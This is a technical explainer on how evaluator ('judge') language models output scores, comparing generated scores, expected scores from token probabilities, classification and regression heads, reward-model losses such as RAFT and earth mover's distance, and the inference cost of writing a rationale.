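# Regression heads and generated text as outputs of evaluator models: inference cost, score resolution and confidence

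## How a language model produces a score

An evaluator model, or judge, is a language model that scores or compares texts, usually ones written by another language model. Developers most often use judges for testing. A developer with two versions of a chatbot and tens of thousands of answers from each can't pay people to grade them all, so a judge grades them instead. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) call this standard practice in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Developers also use judges to filter training data, by sampling several answers to each question, scoring them, and keeping the best. Judges also supply the rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for turning a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. An algorithm adjusts the model towards answers that score well with a judge trained to imitate human preferences. According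 to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many developers now also use judges to create the preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that people used to label by hand.

A judge model has to output something a program can use, normally a number or a choice between two answers. It can write "4" as ordinary text, perhaps after a paragraph of reasoning, and a program then extracts the 4. Or a head, which is a small trained layer, can turn the model's internal state directly into a number. The two methods may differ in speed, accuracy, how fine their scores are, how often they fail to produce one, and how far their confidence can be trusted. Knowing where in the model each output comes from helps in comparing them fairly.

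### One forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers that repeatedly mix in information from the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put the usual number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. The top layer's output at the last token is the internal state, written $h$ below, which summarizes all the text so far.

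The ordinary output layer multiplies $h$ by a large matrix and gets one raw number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits $u$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{u_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{u_w}}$$

A 2026 draft of the same textbook by Jurafsky and Martin gives an example with a four-word vocabulary, in which logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The whole computation from tokens to probabilities is one forward pass, which does not itself produce text. To get text, a program must choose a token, append it to the input, and run the model again. It can choose the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities.

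A head is any circuitry that sits on top of the basic network for a particular task. Jurafsky and Martin also apply the term to the ordinary output layer, which they call the language modeling head. So a score that the model writes as text also comes from a head, the one the model already had.

A language model produces text in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and caches some intermediate vectors for each token to avoid recomputing them. In decoding, it produces output tokens one at a time, and each step has to wait for the previous token and reread the cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) calculates that, for a prompt of $S$ tokens and an output of $T$ tokens, decoding reads $TS + T(T-1)/2$ cached positions. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an output of 200, the total is 219,900.

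Prefill ends with a probability for every possible next token, so *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) counts the first output token as a product of prefill. If a program can read a judge's score from those probabilities or that token, the judge doesn't need to decode any further.

### Four readouts

The generated score is the familiar one. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a rating of a response from 1 to 10 and prescribes the format: a line of step-by-step reasoning, then a line with the score. Most judges of this sort use a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, according to *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025). In the notation of Su and Lease (2026), in *RELISH*, where $x$ is the prompt,

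$$\hat{y}_{\text{generated}} = \text{float}\left(\arg\max_{y}\; p(\text{str}(y) \mid x)\right)$$

Here `str` turns a number into text and `float` turns the text back into a number. If each score is a single token, greedy decoding returns the most likely score.

The expected score uses the same probabilities but averages over them. For a set of allowed scores $\mathcal{S}$,

$$\hat{y}_{\text{expected}} = \frac{\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} s \cdot p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} p(s \mid x)}$$

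The denominator is needed because some probability always goes to tokens that aren't scores. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) covers the case of a commercial model that returns only its five most probable tokens at each position. If the valid scores among the five have probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. This approximates the probability of any score outside the top five as zero.

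Liu, Iter and colleagues proposed this average for judges early on, in *G-Eval* (2023). They had noticed that one digit, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominated the written scores, and that models gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so they sampled 20 scores per item and estimated the probabilities from those.

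The same idea works for verdicts in words. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the total probability of all tokens that amount to "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The result is an expected score on a scale where "no" is 0 and "yes" is 1, and the written verdict reduces that score to one bit.

A classification head drops the vocabulary. It is a new layer with one row of weights for each of $K$ score classes:

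$$p = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Lambert's textbook gives code for a classification head with three classes, which marks each step of a solution as incorrect, neutral or correct. Deshwal and Chawla (2024), in *PHUDGE*, built one with five classes, for scores 1 to 5, on the small language model Phi-3. A program can take either the most likely score or the expected score from such a head, as it can from score tokens. Unlike the score-token method, the head assigns no probability to irrelevant words, but its weights $W$ start untrained and must be learned from scored examples.

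A regression head is smaller still. It has one row of weights and no softmax:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{regression}} = w^{\top} h + b$$

A regression head can output any real number, such as 3.65, or even 5.3 on a five-point scale if the output isn't clipped. Some versions compute the score from the hidden state at the last token, and others from the average of all tokens' hidden states. Su and Lease also mention a hybrid that uses the raw logit of one designated vocabulary token as the score, so the ordinary output layer serves as the regression head.

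These layers are tiny compared with the backbone, the model beneath them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an internal state of 16,384 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its output matrix has about 2.1 billion entries. A five-class head on the same state would need 81,920 weights, and a regression head would need 16,384, not counting the constants.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge processes an answer and puts these probabilities on the five scores:

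| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The most likely score is 4, so greedy decoding writes "4". The expected score is 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.65. If the program samples at random instead, it writes "4" in about 45% of runs and "1" in about 5%. The average over many runs approaches 3.65, so repeated sampling can be used when a company doesn't disclose the probabilities.

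Suppose a second answer has probabilities 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.40. Its most likely score is again 4, but its expected score is 4.20. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking the maximum is not one-to-one, so quite different distributions can produce the same score.

A classification head with these probabilities would give the same pairs of numbers. A regression head outputs only one number. A score of 3.65 could reflect either the spread-out distribution in the table or near certainty that the answer belongs between 3 and 4, and the output doesn't show which.

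### Scalar reward models

The scalar reward model, long the standard model for supplying rewards, has the same one-number layer as a regression head. Its training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a person preferred and one that the person rejected, rather than answers labeled with numerical scores.

To learn from pairs, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives every item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Lambert writes each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the reward from the head, and divides through by $e^{r_1}$:

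$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The training loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which shrinks as the preferred answer pulls ahead.

In a scalar reward model, rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 give the first answer a probability of $\sigma(1.5)$, or about 0.82, of being preferred. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference. A reward of 4 therefore does not mean four out of five, and it can be interpreted only by comparison with another answer's reward. It is easy to mistake a reward for a rating because a scalar reward model and a regression head trained on 1-to-5 ratings have identical code for the layer.

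### Readout, loss and rationale

The terms "generative judge" and "regression judge" each combine three separate decisions, though they sound like names for two kinds of model. The decisions are the readout, the training loss, and whether the judge writes a rationale (some reasoning about the text) before the score. The training loss is the quantity that training minimizes. For text, it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token. For a regression head, it is usually squared error, the squared difference between the predicted and true scores.

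Su and Lease call prediction methods and training regimes "largely orthogonal", though they grant that some pairings are more natural than others. One of their examples is regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), which computes an expected score from ordinary token probabilities but trains the backbone with squared error on that score. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts two such pairings in one model. In fast mode, which is trained with a loss of the Bradley-Terry form, the model compares two answers through the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first output token. One extra word in the prompt switches it to slow mode, in which it writes its reasoning and then a verdict.

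| Judge | Readout | Loss used to train the scoring | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | generated score | none | yes |
| G-Eval, Liu and colleagues | expected score | none | no |
| RAFT, as in Su and Lease | expected score | squared error | no |
| Regression version of PHUDGE, Deshwal and Chawla | regression head | squared error | no |
| Standard reward model, Lambert | one-number head | Bradley-Terry | no |
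| Fast mode, Wu and colleagues | probabilities of "A" and "B" | Bradley-Terry form, plus a penalty for probability on other tokens | no |
| Slow mode, Wu and colleagues | generated verdict | reinforcement learning | yes |

G-Eval is marked "no" even though Liu and colleagues use the term "chain of thought", which usually means written reasoning. They use it for a list of evaluation steps that the model generates from the task description and the criteria. The list goes into the prompt, and the model then scores each text without first reasoning about that particular text.

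The expected score is the method most easily mistaken for text generation, because it uses the ordinary output layer and the tokens "1" to "5", but it needs no generated text. If the prompt ends just where the score belongs, for instance after "Score:", prefill produces the probabilities of all five score tokens at once, and a program uses them to compute the average score. This takes one forward pass, the same as for a regression head. Su and Lease rate this family of methods as computationally demanding because it may have to sample several outputs or go through a grid of candidate numbers. That reason applies to numbers such as "3.5" that take several tokens to write, but not to the five single-token scores, whose probabilities are all in the first distribution.

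A rationale changes the picture for every readout. The model must then decode the reasoning first, whatever happens afterwards, and a regression head that waits for the reasoning to finish waits just as long as a program looking for a written "4". It also makes the expected score harder to define, because the probabilities now depend on which rationale the model happened to write. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for scoring image and video captions, has the full formula. With possible rationales $R_j$, the probability of score $i$ is

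$$p(i) = \sum_j p(i \mid R_j)\, p(R_j)$$

A judge model cannot enumerate every rationale, so in practice it writes one and the expected score is computed from the probabilities that follow it. This approximates the average over all rationales well only if the expected score hardly varies from one rationale to another.

### The complaints of 2024

The case for replacing written scores with heads has seldom had a blunter statement than in the PHUDGE report. In 2024 Deshwal and Chawla were training Phi-3 to write feedback on an answer, followed by a score from 1 to 5, and they listed four things wrong with the arrangement:

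1. It is slow, in training and especially in use, because the model produces its output one token at a time.
2. The score may be missing. The model might not reach it within the token limit, which was 256 in their case, or might never write it.
3. The confidence is doubtful. Even the probability of the score token is, in their view, not an accurate measure of how confident the model is in its prediction.
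4. The scores are whole numbers, so the smallest error other than zero is a full point.

Deshwal and Chawla went on to train classification and regression heads instead. Their four complaints about generated scores concern different design decisions. Writing feedback before the score causes most of the slowness and the risk of running out of tokens. A judge asked for only a digit would largely avoid both problems, though it could still write something else. The complaint about whole numbers applies to the most likely score but not to the expected score, which Liu and colleagues had proposed a year earlier largely for this reason. The complaint about confidence is the least settled. Deshwal and Chawla thought a classification head gave better control over confidence, but its probabilities and those of the score token they distrusted both come from a softmax over the backbone's internal state.

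## Theory: what each output can express and what its training rewards

A softmax over five scores can express any distribution over those scores, whether a new head or the ordinary output layer computes it. The final score depends on the training loss, which shapes the distribution, and on the rule that reduces the distribution to one number.

### Which number to report

Suppose a judge assigns probability $p(y)$ to each possible true score $y$ of a text and has to report a single number $v$. The best $v$ depends on how errors are penalized.

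If only an exact match counts, reporting $v$ succeeds with probability $p(v)$, so the most likely score is the best report. Greedy decoding returns that score and is therefore optimal for exact matches. If errors count by their square, write $\mu$ for the mean of $y$ and expand:

$$E[(y-v)^2] = E[(y-\mu)^2] + 2(\mu-v)\,E[y-\mu] + (\mu-v)^2 = \text{Var}(y) + (\mu-v)^2$$

The middle term vanishes because $y-\mu$ averages to zero. The variance does not depend on $v$, so the best report is $v=\mu$, the expected score. For absolute error, the best report is the median. Raising $v$ slightly increases the error for scores below $v$ and reduces it for scores above, so the expected error is smallest when the probabilities below and above $v$ are equal.

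Reporting the most likely score and reporting the mean can give very different results. Suppose a text's true score is 0 with probability 0.51 and 10 with probability 0.49. The most likely score is 0 and the mean is 4.9. Reporting 0 gives an expected squared error of 0.49 × 100 = 49, and reporting 4.9 lowers it to about 25. But 0 is exactly right 51% of the time, and 4.9 never is.

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) turns this textbook statistics into a method for language models, called RAIL. RAIL samples several answers from the model and reports their mean or median, depending on the error measure. In the paper's example, a model predicting the star rating of a product review gives a probability of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three and 0.4 to five. The most likely rating is 5, the median is 3, and the mean is 3.2. They also point out that the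 mean is the best score for ranking if the penalty for putting two items in the wrong order is the difference between their true scores. That matters for judges because developers often only want to know which answer is better.

RAIL must use the model's distribution in place of the unknown true one. This is justified because cross-entropy, the pretraining loss, is strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest only at the true distribution. With 16 samples per item, RAIL cut the typical error (root mean squared error) of Google's PaLM-2 models on a 0-to-5 sentence similarity task from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. The effect on ranking was bigger, with the largest model rising from 0.905 to 0.961 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The benefit generally shrank as models grew. Larger models sometimes had more concentrated distributions,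 and when nearly all the probability is on one score, the mean and the most likely score are almost the same.

### Cross-entropy and distance

RAIL changes only the readout, but the cross-entropy loss is also a problem because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the true score is 1 and the judge puts 0.6 on "1". The loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51, whether the other 0.4 goes to "2" or to "5", even though the expected score is 1.4 in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

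Image classification researchers noticed before language models were used as judges that cross-entropy ignores how far a wrong class is from the correct one. *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Hou, Yu and Samaras, 2016) describes two networks that each assign a probability of 0.1 to "adult" for a photo of an adult. One gives more probability to "teen" and the other to "baby", but their cross-entropy is identical.

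It is less clear how much this matters. Because cross-entropy is strictly proper, a flexible enough model with enough data learns the true distribution anyway, including the right probabilities for distant scores. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, defend ordinary next-token training for numbers, and their heads trained with plain cross-entropy did about as well as standard regression heads. In practice, though, the fit is always imperfect, and the distance problem arises because the loss does not account for how far the misplaced probability is from the correct score.

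*Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RAFT, quantifies this in two lemmas. Let scores run from 0 to $N$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which equals the model's expected cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value.

By Lemma 1, the squared distance between the model's most likely score and the true mean can be at least $(N/2)^2$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The proof uses a two-point distribution like the one above. If the true distribution puts probability 0.51 on 0 and 0.49 on 10, and the model swaps the two probabilities, $\varepsilon$ is only about 0.0008, but the model's most likely score is 10 and the true mean is 4.9.

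Lemma 2 shows that the squared distance between the model's expected score and the true mean can still reach at least $(N/4)^2\varepsilon$. In the swapped example, the model's expected score is 5.1 instead of 4.9.

The gap in Lemma 1 does not shrink as the model improves, so only a different readout removes it. The gap in Lemma 2 does shrink, and Pinsker's inequality bounds its average square by $N^2\varepsilon/2$, where $N$ is the width of the scale and $\varepsilon$ is the excess cross-entropy. On a scale of 1 to 5 ($N = 4$), an excess cross-entropy of 0.01 therefore allows a root-mean-square gap of at most about 0.28 points. That is tolerable in a rough rating but a problem when the judge has to separate two answers of nearly equal quality.

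### Two repairs

One is the RAFT loss, the squared error of the expected score:

$$\ell_{\text{RAFT}} = \Big(y^* - \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} y\, p(y \mid x)\Big)^2$$

Here $y^*$ is the true score and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed scores. In the example where the true score is 1, the loss is 0.16 if the remaining 0.4 of the probability is on "2" and 2.56 if it is on "5". Training needs no sampling because the program can look up the probability of every allowed score.

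Lemma 3 shows that a judge restricted to whole-number tokens can still match a target such as 3.65 under this loss. As long as $\mathcal{S}$ contains the lowest and highest possible scores, the distribution that minimizes the expected RAFT loss has exactly the true mean, because any number between two endpoints is a weighted average of them. For example, a judge can express 3.65 by putting probability 0.3375 on "1" and 0.6625 on "5", without using the tokens in between. Like the strict properness of cross-entropy, this result describes the ideal minimum and does not guarantee that training reaches it.

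The other repair keeps the whole distribution in view. The earth mover's distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. For ordered classes, Hou and colleagues train on a squared version with a simple closed form. Let $F_i$ be the total probability the model puts on scores up to $i$. Then

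$$\ell_{\text{EMD}^2} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(F_i - \mathbf{1}[y^* \le i]\big)^2$$

where the bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a true score of 1 and the stray 0.4 on "2", only the first term is nonzero and the loss is 0.16. With the 0.4 on "5", the first four terms are each 0.16 and the loss is 0.64.

Forecasters have used the same formula since 1969 under the name "ranked probability score". *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes it as the Brier score, a squared error on probabilities, applied to cumulative probabilities, and notes that it is strictly proper. Each term is a squared error on the yes-or-no event "the score is at most $i$", so its expected value is lowest when $F_i$ equals the true probability of that event. Because the cumulative probabilities determine the distribution,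 only the true distribution minimizes the expected loss, even though the loss also takes account of distance.

The squaring is essential for that. Without it, and with a single correct score, the loss is just the average distance of the probability from the truth:

$$\sum_{i} p_i\,|v_i - y^*|$$

*Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) gives this formula for one version of the number token loss, which Zausinger and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Regress, Don't Guess*. The loss is linear in the probabilities, so when used alone it is lowest if the model puts all the probability on one score, the median of the true distribution. In practice, developers add it to cross-entropy, which favors spreading the probability to match the true distribution.

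Recent evaluators use both the squared and the unsquared earth mover's distance. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) trains heads for scores of 1 to 5 with the squared distance and outputs the expected score. *Rigel* (2026), which scores image and video captions, uses the unsquared distance to train a model to match a teacher's whole distribution over the tokens "1" to "5". This distance is zero only when the model's distribution equals the teacher's, so the collapse onto one score does not occur.

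### RAFT as a head with fixed weights

RAFT uses ordinary text tokens, so it looks like the opposite of a regression head. Lukasik and colleagues show in the RAFT paper that when each score is a single token, it is a head too. Write $U$ for the ordinary output matrix and $h$ for the internal state. Then the two predictions are

$$\hat{y}_{\text{RAFT}} = w^{\top}\,\text{softmax}(U h), \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{regression}} = w^{\top} h + b$$

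RAFT fixes the weights $w$ in advance: 1 for the token "1", 2 for "2" and so on, and 0 for every token that isn't a score. Training changes the backbone and the output matrix, which come before these weights.

The softmax also keeps RAFT's score from exceeding the top of the scale, which a regression head's score can do. But the formula as written doesn't divide by the total probability of the score tokens, so a judge that puts 90% of its probability on 4 and the rest on tokens that aren't scores gives a 3.6. Dividing by the total fixes this, though Lukasik and colleagues found that it made little difference after training.

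The RAFT paper treats the starting point as more important. Before fine-tuning, RAFT's prediction is the same as RAIL's, so it starts with what the model learned about ratings in pretraining, while a new regression head starts with arbitrary weights. This explanation is a hypothesis about optimization and doesn't follow from any of the lemmas, but the paper's experiments are consistent with it. RAFT mostly beat regression heads when the backbone was pretrained and lost to them when it was randomly initialized.

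In principle, RAFT does not need the meaning of the digits. When Lukasik and colleagues replaced "1" to "5" with the letters "a" to "e", the error hardly changed on most of their datasets. Training only has to move probability between tokens until the weighted sum matches the target score, and a matching sum does not establish what an individual token's probability means.

### What squared error leaves free

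Suppose the target is 3. A judge can put all its probability on "3", or half on "1" and half on "5". Both distributions have an expected score of 3, so the RAFT loss is zero for both, even though the first represents complete certainty and the second has the widest spread the scale allows.

Five probabilities that sum to one have four degrees of freedom. Fixing the mean uses up one, and squared error does not constrain the other three, even when the labels are noisy. *REAL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for judges, splits the expected squared error into the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean, plus the variance of the labels. The spread of the judge's own distribution does not affect that variance. If half of all raters give a text 1 and the other half give it 5, RAFT training assigns the same expected loss to a judge that is certain of 3 as to one that predicts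 the actual split.

When a judge has trained on squared error alone, the spread of its score probabilities comes from pretraining and the path the optimizer took. Lukasik and colleagues found that the spread over digits grew on average during RAFT training, and they think this is beneficial. It may be, but the loss never rewarded a wide spread on hard texts and a narrow one on easy texts, so a wider spread is weak evidence that the judge's uncertainty is better founded.

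A nearby loss has the opposite defect. Instead of squaring the error of the average score, one can average the squared errors of the individual scores:

$$\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} p(y \mid x)\,(y^* - y)^2 = \ell_{\text{RAFT}} + \text{Var}_p(y)$$

The identity holds when the probabilities of the allowed scores sum to one. The extra term penalizes spread. Lemma 4, in the RAFT paper's appendix, shows that this loss is lowest when all the probability is on the allowed score nearest the true mean. A judge trained this way would learn to appear certain of every score, and it could no longer express 3.65 with whole-number tokens.

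The table compares the losses on the earlier example, in which the true score is 1 and the judge assigns probability 0.6 to "1". The last column gives the distribution that minimizes each loss's expected value when that loss is used alone.

| Loss | Other 0.4 on "2" | Other 0.4 on "5" | Ideal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | the true one |
| RAFT | 0.16 | 2.56 | any with the true mean |
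| Averaged squared error (Lemma 4) | 0.40 | 6.40 | all on the score nearest the true mean |
| Number token loss | 0.40 | 1.60 | all on the median |
| Squared earth mover's | 0.16 | 0.64 | the true one |

Adding the two losses is another way to get both properties. The true distribution minimizes cross-entropy, and its mean minimizes RAFT's loss, so it minimizes any weighted sum of the two. It is the only minimizer because no other distribution minimizes cross-entropy. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar sum for essays without images, combining cross-entropy with a penalty on the distance between the expected score and the true one. This penalty is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so the argument holds only approximately for this method.

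A plain regression head outputs a single score with no estimate of spread. Trained on squared error, it learns only the mean rating, which is 3 for a text whose raters split evenly between 1 and 5. A developer can add a second output for the standard deviation and train the two together as the parameters of a normal distribution, one of several such heads that Song and Bahri describe. For the divided raters, this would give a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, which reflects their disagreement, although the distribution peaks at a score that nobody gave. A softmax over the five scores can represent the split directly by putting half the probability on 1 and half on 5.

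Deshwal and Chawla complain that a score token's probability is a poor guide to confidence, but the theory gives no reason to expect a classification head to be inherently better. A head and a set of score tokens trained with the same strictly proper loss have the same target. If either is trained on squared error alone, it has no target for its spread. Calibration tests are needed to measure how close real judges come to that shared target.

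### Digits as ever finer bins

The discussion so far assumes one token per score. A judge that writes "3.65" produces several tokens, and the probability of the whole number is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Song and Bahri analyze what such a sequence can express. Their model is a small decoder that can be attached to any network and writes numbers digit by digit, but the same reasoning applies to numbers a language model writes itself.

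Each digit of a generated score narrows the interval that contains it. In binary, with values between 0 and 1, the sequence 0, 1, 1 narrows the interval to [0, 1/2), then [1/4, 1/2), then [3/8, 1/2). In decimal, on a scale from 0 to 10, the sequence 3, 6, 5 narrows it to [3, 4), then [3.6, 3.7), then [3.65, 3.66). In general, $k$ digits in base $B$ distinguish $B^k$ bins, each with a width of $B^{-k}$ times the scale. A classification head is the special case of a sequence of length one, so it needs 1,000 rows of weights to distinguish 1,000 classes, whereas three decimal digits need ten digit tokens in the vocabulary and three decoding steps.

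Such a judge can represent two humps, long tails or anything else, up to the width of a bin. But finer bins need more data. For binary digits, Song and Bahri prove a formula for the error when the model estimates a smooth density $f$ on the interval from 0 to 1, using $N$ examples and $k$ digits. The error is the squared difference between the true and estimated densities, added up over the interval and averaged over possible samples:

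$$R = \frac{2^{-2k}}{12}\int_0^1 f'(y)^2\,dy \;+\; \frac{2^k}{N} \;+\; O\!\left(2^{-4k} + \tfrac{1}{N}\right)$$

The first term is the error from using a constant estimate within each bin, and each extra digit cuts it to a quarter. The second term is the error from noise, which doubles with each extra digit because each bin then has half as many examples. The last term is small.

Setting the derivative of the two main terms to zero gives the best number of bins, $\left(\tfrac{N}{6}\int f'^2\right)^{1/3}$. Song and Bahri tested a bell curve centered on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25 before truncation to the range 0 to 1. The integral for this curve is about 9.5, so the best number of bins is about 30 with 16,384 examples, close to the 32 bins (five binary digits) that worked best in their experiment. With 1,000 examples it would be about 12. Each additional binary digit doubles the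 number of bins and therefore requires eight times as much data.

This theorem is not a reliable guide to the right scale for a judge. It assumes that all $N$ examples come from the same distribution, while a judge scores a different text each time and has to generalize. It also assumes a model that can fit any distribution over the bins, including the noise. With only 1,024 examples and more than nine digits, the decoder did much better than the formula predicts, apparently because it tended to produce smooth distributions rather than jagged ones. The ordinary histogram head, a softmax over all the bins, matched the formula closely.

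Digits also bring back the problem of distance in a worse form, because cross-entropy weights every digit position equally. A judge that puts a probability of 0.6 on the correct digit incurs a loss of 0.51 whether that digit is the 3 or the 5 in 3.65. Distance penalties on individual digits help only in part. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Token-level Supervision* that such penalties don't account for the size of the whole number: for a target of 100, both 101 and 200 have a single digit that is off by one. They instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a complete number and its reward is the negative squared error of that number.

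On average, that reward equals minus the loss in Lemma 4, so the theory predicts that training on it will narrow the distribution towards a single value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may narrow the distribution, but they report better accuracy. That may be a good trade-off for someone who wants only a point estimate.

### Rounded and bounded labels

Another weakness of cross-entropy on digits is that it needs an exact number as its target, while many labels specify only a range. A measurement reported as 1.2 means a value between 1.15 and 1.25, and a test may show only that a value exceeds some limit. Developers usually drop such labels or replace each one with a representative number, which the model then learns to reproduce.

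Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, published a better treatment in November 2026. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all numbers compatible with the label. If $A$ is the set of compatible numbers,

$$\ell = -\log \sum_{y \in A} p(y \mid x)$$

For an exact label, this loss is ordinary cross-entropy. For an interval, the sum may have thousands of terms, but it takes little compute because the numbers form a tree of digits. Suppose the label is "between 440 and 449". Every three-digit number that starts with 44 qualifies, so the sum is the probability of writing 44 as the first two digits, and the third digit gets no target.

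The interval from 237 to 684 contains 448 numbers. These are all the numbers that start with 3, 4 or 5, those whose first two digits are 24 to 29 or 60 to 67, and the numbers 237 to 239 and 680 to 684. The program needs the model's next-digit probabilities only along the digits of 237 and 684, which takes five distributions. In general, an interval of $d$-digit numbers needs at most $2d$. In the paper's tests, the time and memory for an update stayed nearly constant as the number of possible values grew from a hundred to a million.

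In one experiment, they hid a known distribution from the model and gave it exact values for only a tenth of the training examples, with intervals and bounds for the rest. The error in the recovered distribution was 0.0070 with the new loss, 0.0159 when they discarded the intervals and bounds, and 0.0292 when they replaced them with representative numbers. The other tests used drug-safety measurements and program running times, so nobody has yet shown that the method improves a judge.

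Yan and colleagues also trained with the continuous ranked probability score, a loss that accounts for distance between scores. It extends the ranked probability score to a fine grid of numbers and is likewise strictly proper. Plain cross-entropy on exact labels, which ignores distance, still did slightly better when measured by the ranked probability score itself (0.2165 against 0.2197, where lower is better). The distance-aware loss may have been at a disadvantage because, to save computation, training checked only two of 9,999 possible thresholds per example. Still, the result supports Song and Bahri's view that ignoring distance need not hurt performance when the model can fit the distribution well.

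A human rating of 4 on a five-point scale is arguably a rounded label, standing for anything from 3.5 to 4.5. Yan and colleagues prove that labels rounded to fixed, separate bins determine only the total probability of each bin. If every rater gives whole numbers, the data can't show how opinion is distributed between 3.5 and 4.5, and the decimals in a judge model's score of 3.65 come from averaging or from the model's own smoothness.

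## Measurements of inference cost

Deshwal and Chawla's first objection to generated scores was that they are slow to produce. The delay depends on how much text the judge generates and how many requests the hardware handles at once. Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the published timings.

### Why decoding is slow

Inference speed depends on how many arithmetic operations a graphics processor (GPU) performs per second and how fast it reads data from its memory. Suppose a GPU performs 300 trillion operations and reads 2 terabytes per second, about the peak speeds of Nvidia's A100, and the judge has 8 billion weights of 16 bits (2 bytes) each, or 16 gigabytes in all.

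Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. For a prompt of 1,500 tokens, prefill therefore takes

$$\frac{2 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 1{,}500}{300\times10^{12}} = 0.08 \text{ seconds}$$

Reading the weights takes only 0.008 seconds, because the GPU reads each weight once and applies it to all 1,500 tokens.

In decoding, the GPU has to read all 16 gigabytes again for every new token. Each read still takes 0.008 seconds, but the arithmetic for one token takes only 0.00005 seconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. Generating a 256-token rationale takes about 2 seconds (256 × 0.008), roughly 25 times as long as the prefill, but adds only 17% (256/1,500) to the arithmetic.

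A server can use the idle circuits by decoding many requests together, because it then reads the weights only once per step for the whole batch. With 150 requests, the arithmetic for each step takes as long as reading the weights. If nothing else slowed decoding, a rationale would add little more than its 17%.

The cached vectors limit how much batching helps, because each request has its own. Llama 3.1 8B stores 128 kilobytes per token, or about 0.2 gigabytes for this prompt. With 150 requests, each decoding step reads 16 gigabytes of weights and 32 gigabytes of cache, which takes 0.024 seconds. The 256 steps take 6.1 seconds, or 0.04 seconds per request.

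| | No rationale | 256-token rationale | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 0.08 s | 2.13 s | 27 |
| 150 requests together, time per request | 0.08 s | 0.12 s | 1.5 |
| Arithmetic only | 0.08 s | 0.094 s | 1.17 |

Real software falls short of these peak speeds, but the same judge writing the same rationale can plausibly be 27 times as expensive or only 1.5 times, depending on batch size. Batching lowers the cost per request without shortening the wait. Each request in the large batch still takes more than 6 seconds to finish its rationale, which is fine for grading a test set overnight but too slow for screening a chatbot's answers before users see them.

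### Scores without a rationale

Compared with using a regression head, reading the score-token probabilities after prefill adds only the work of the output layer, which has about 525 million weights in Llama 3.1 8B. Reading these weights from memory once takes half a millisecond, compared with 80 milliseconds for the prefill. A program that needs only the tokens "1" to "5" could skip the rows of the output layer for all other tokens.

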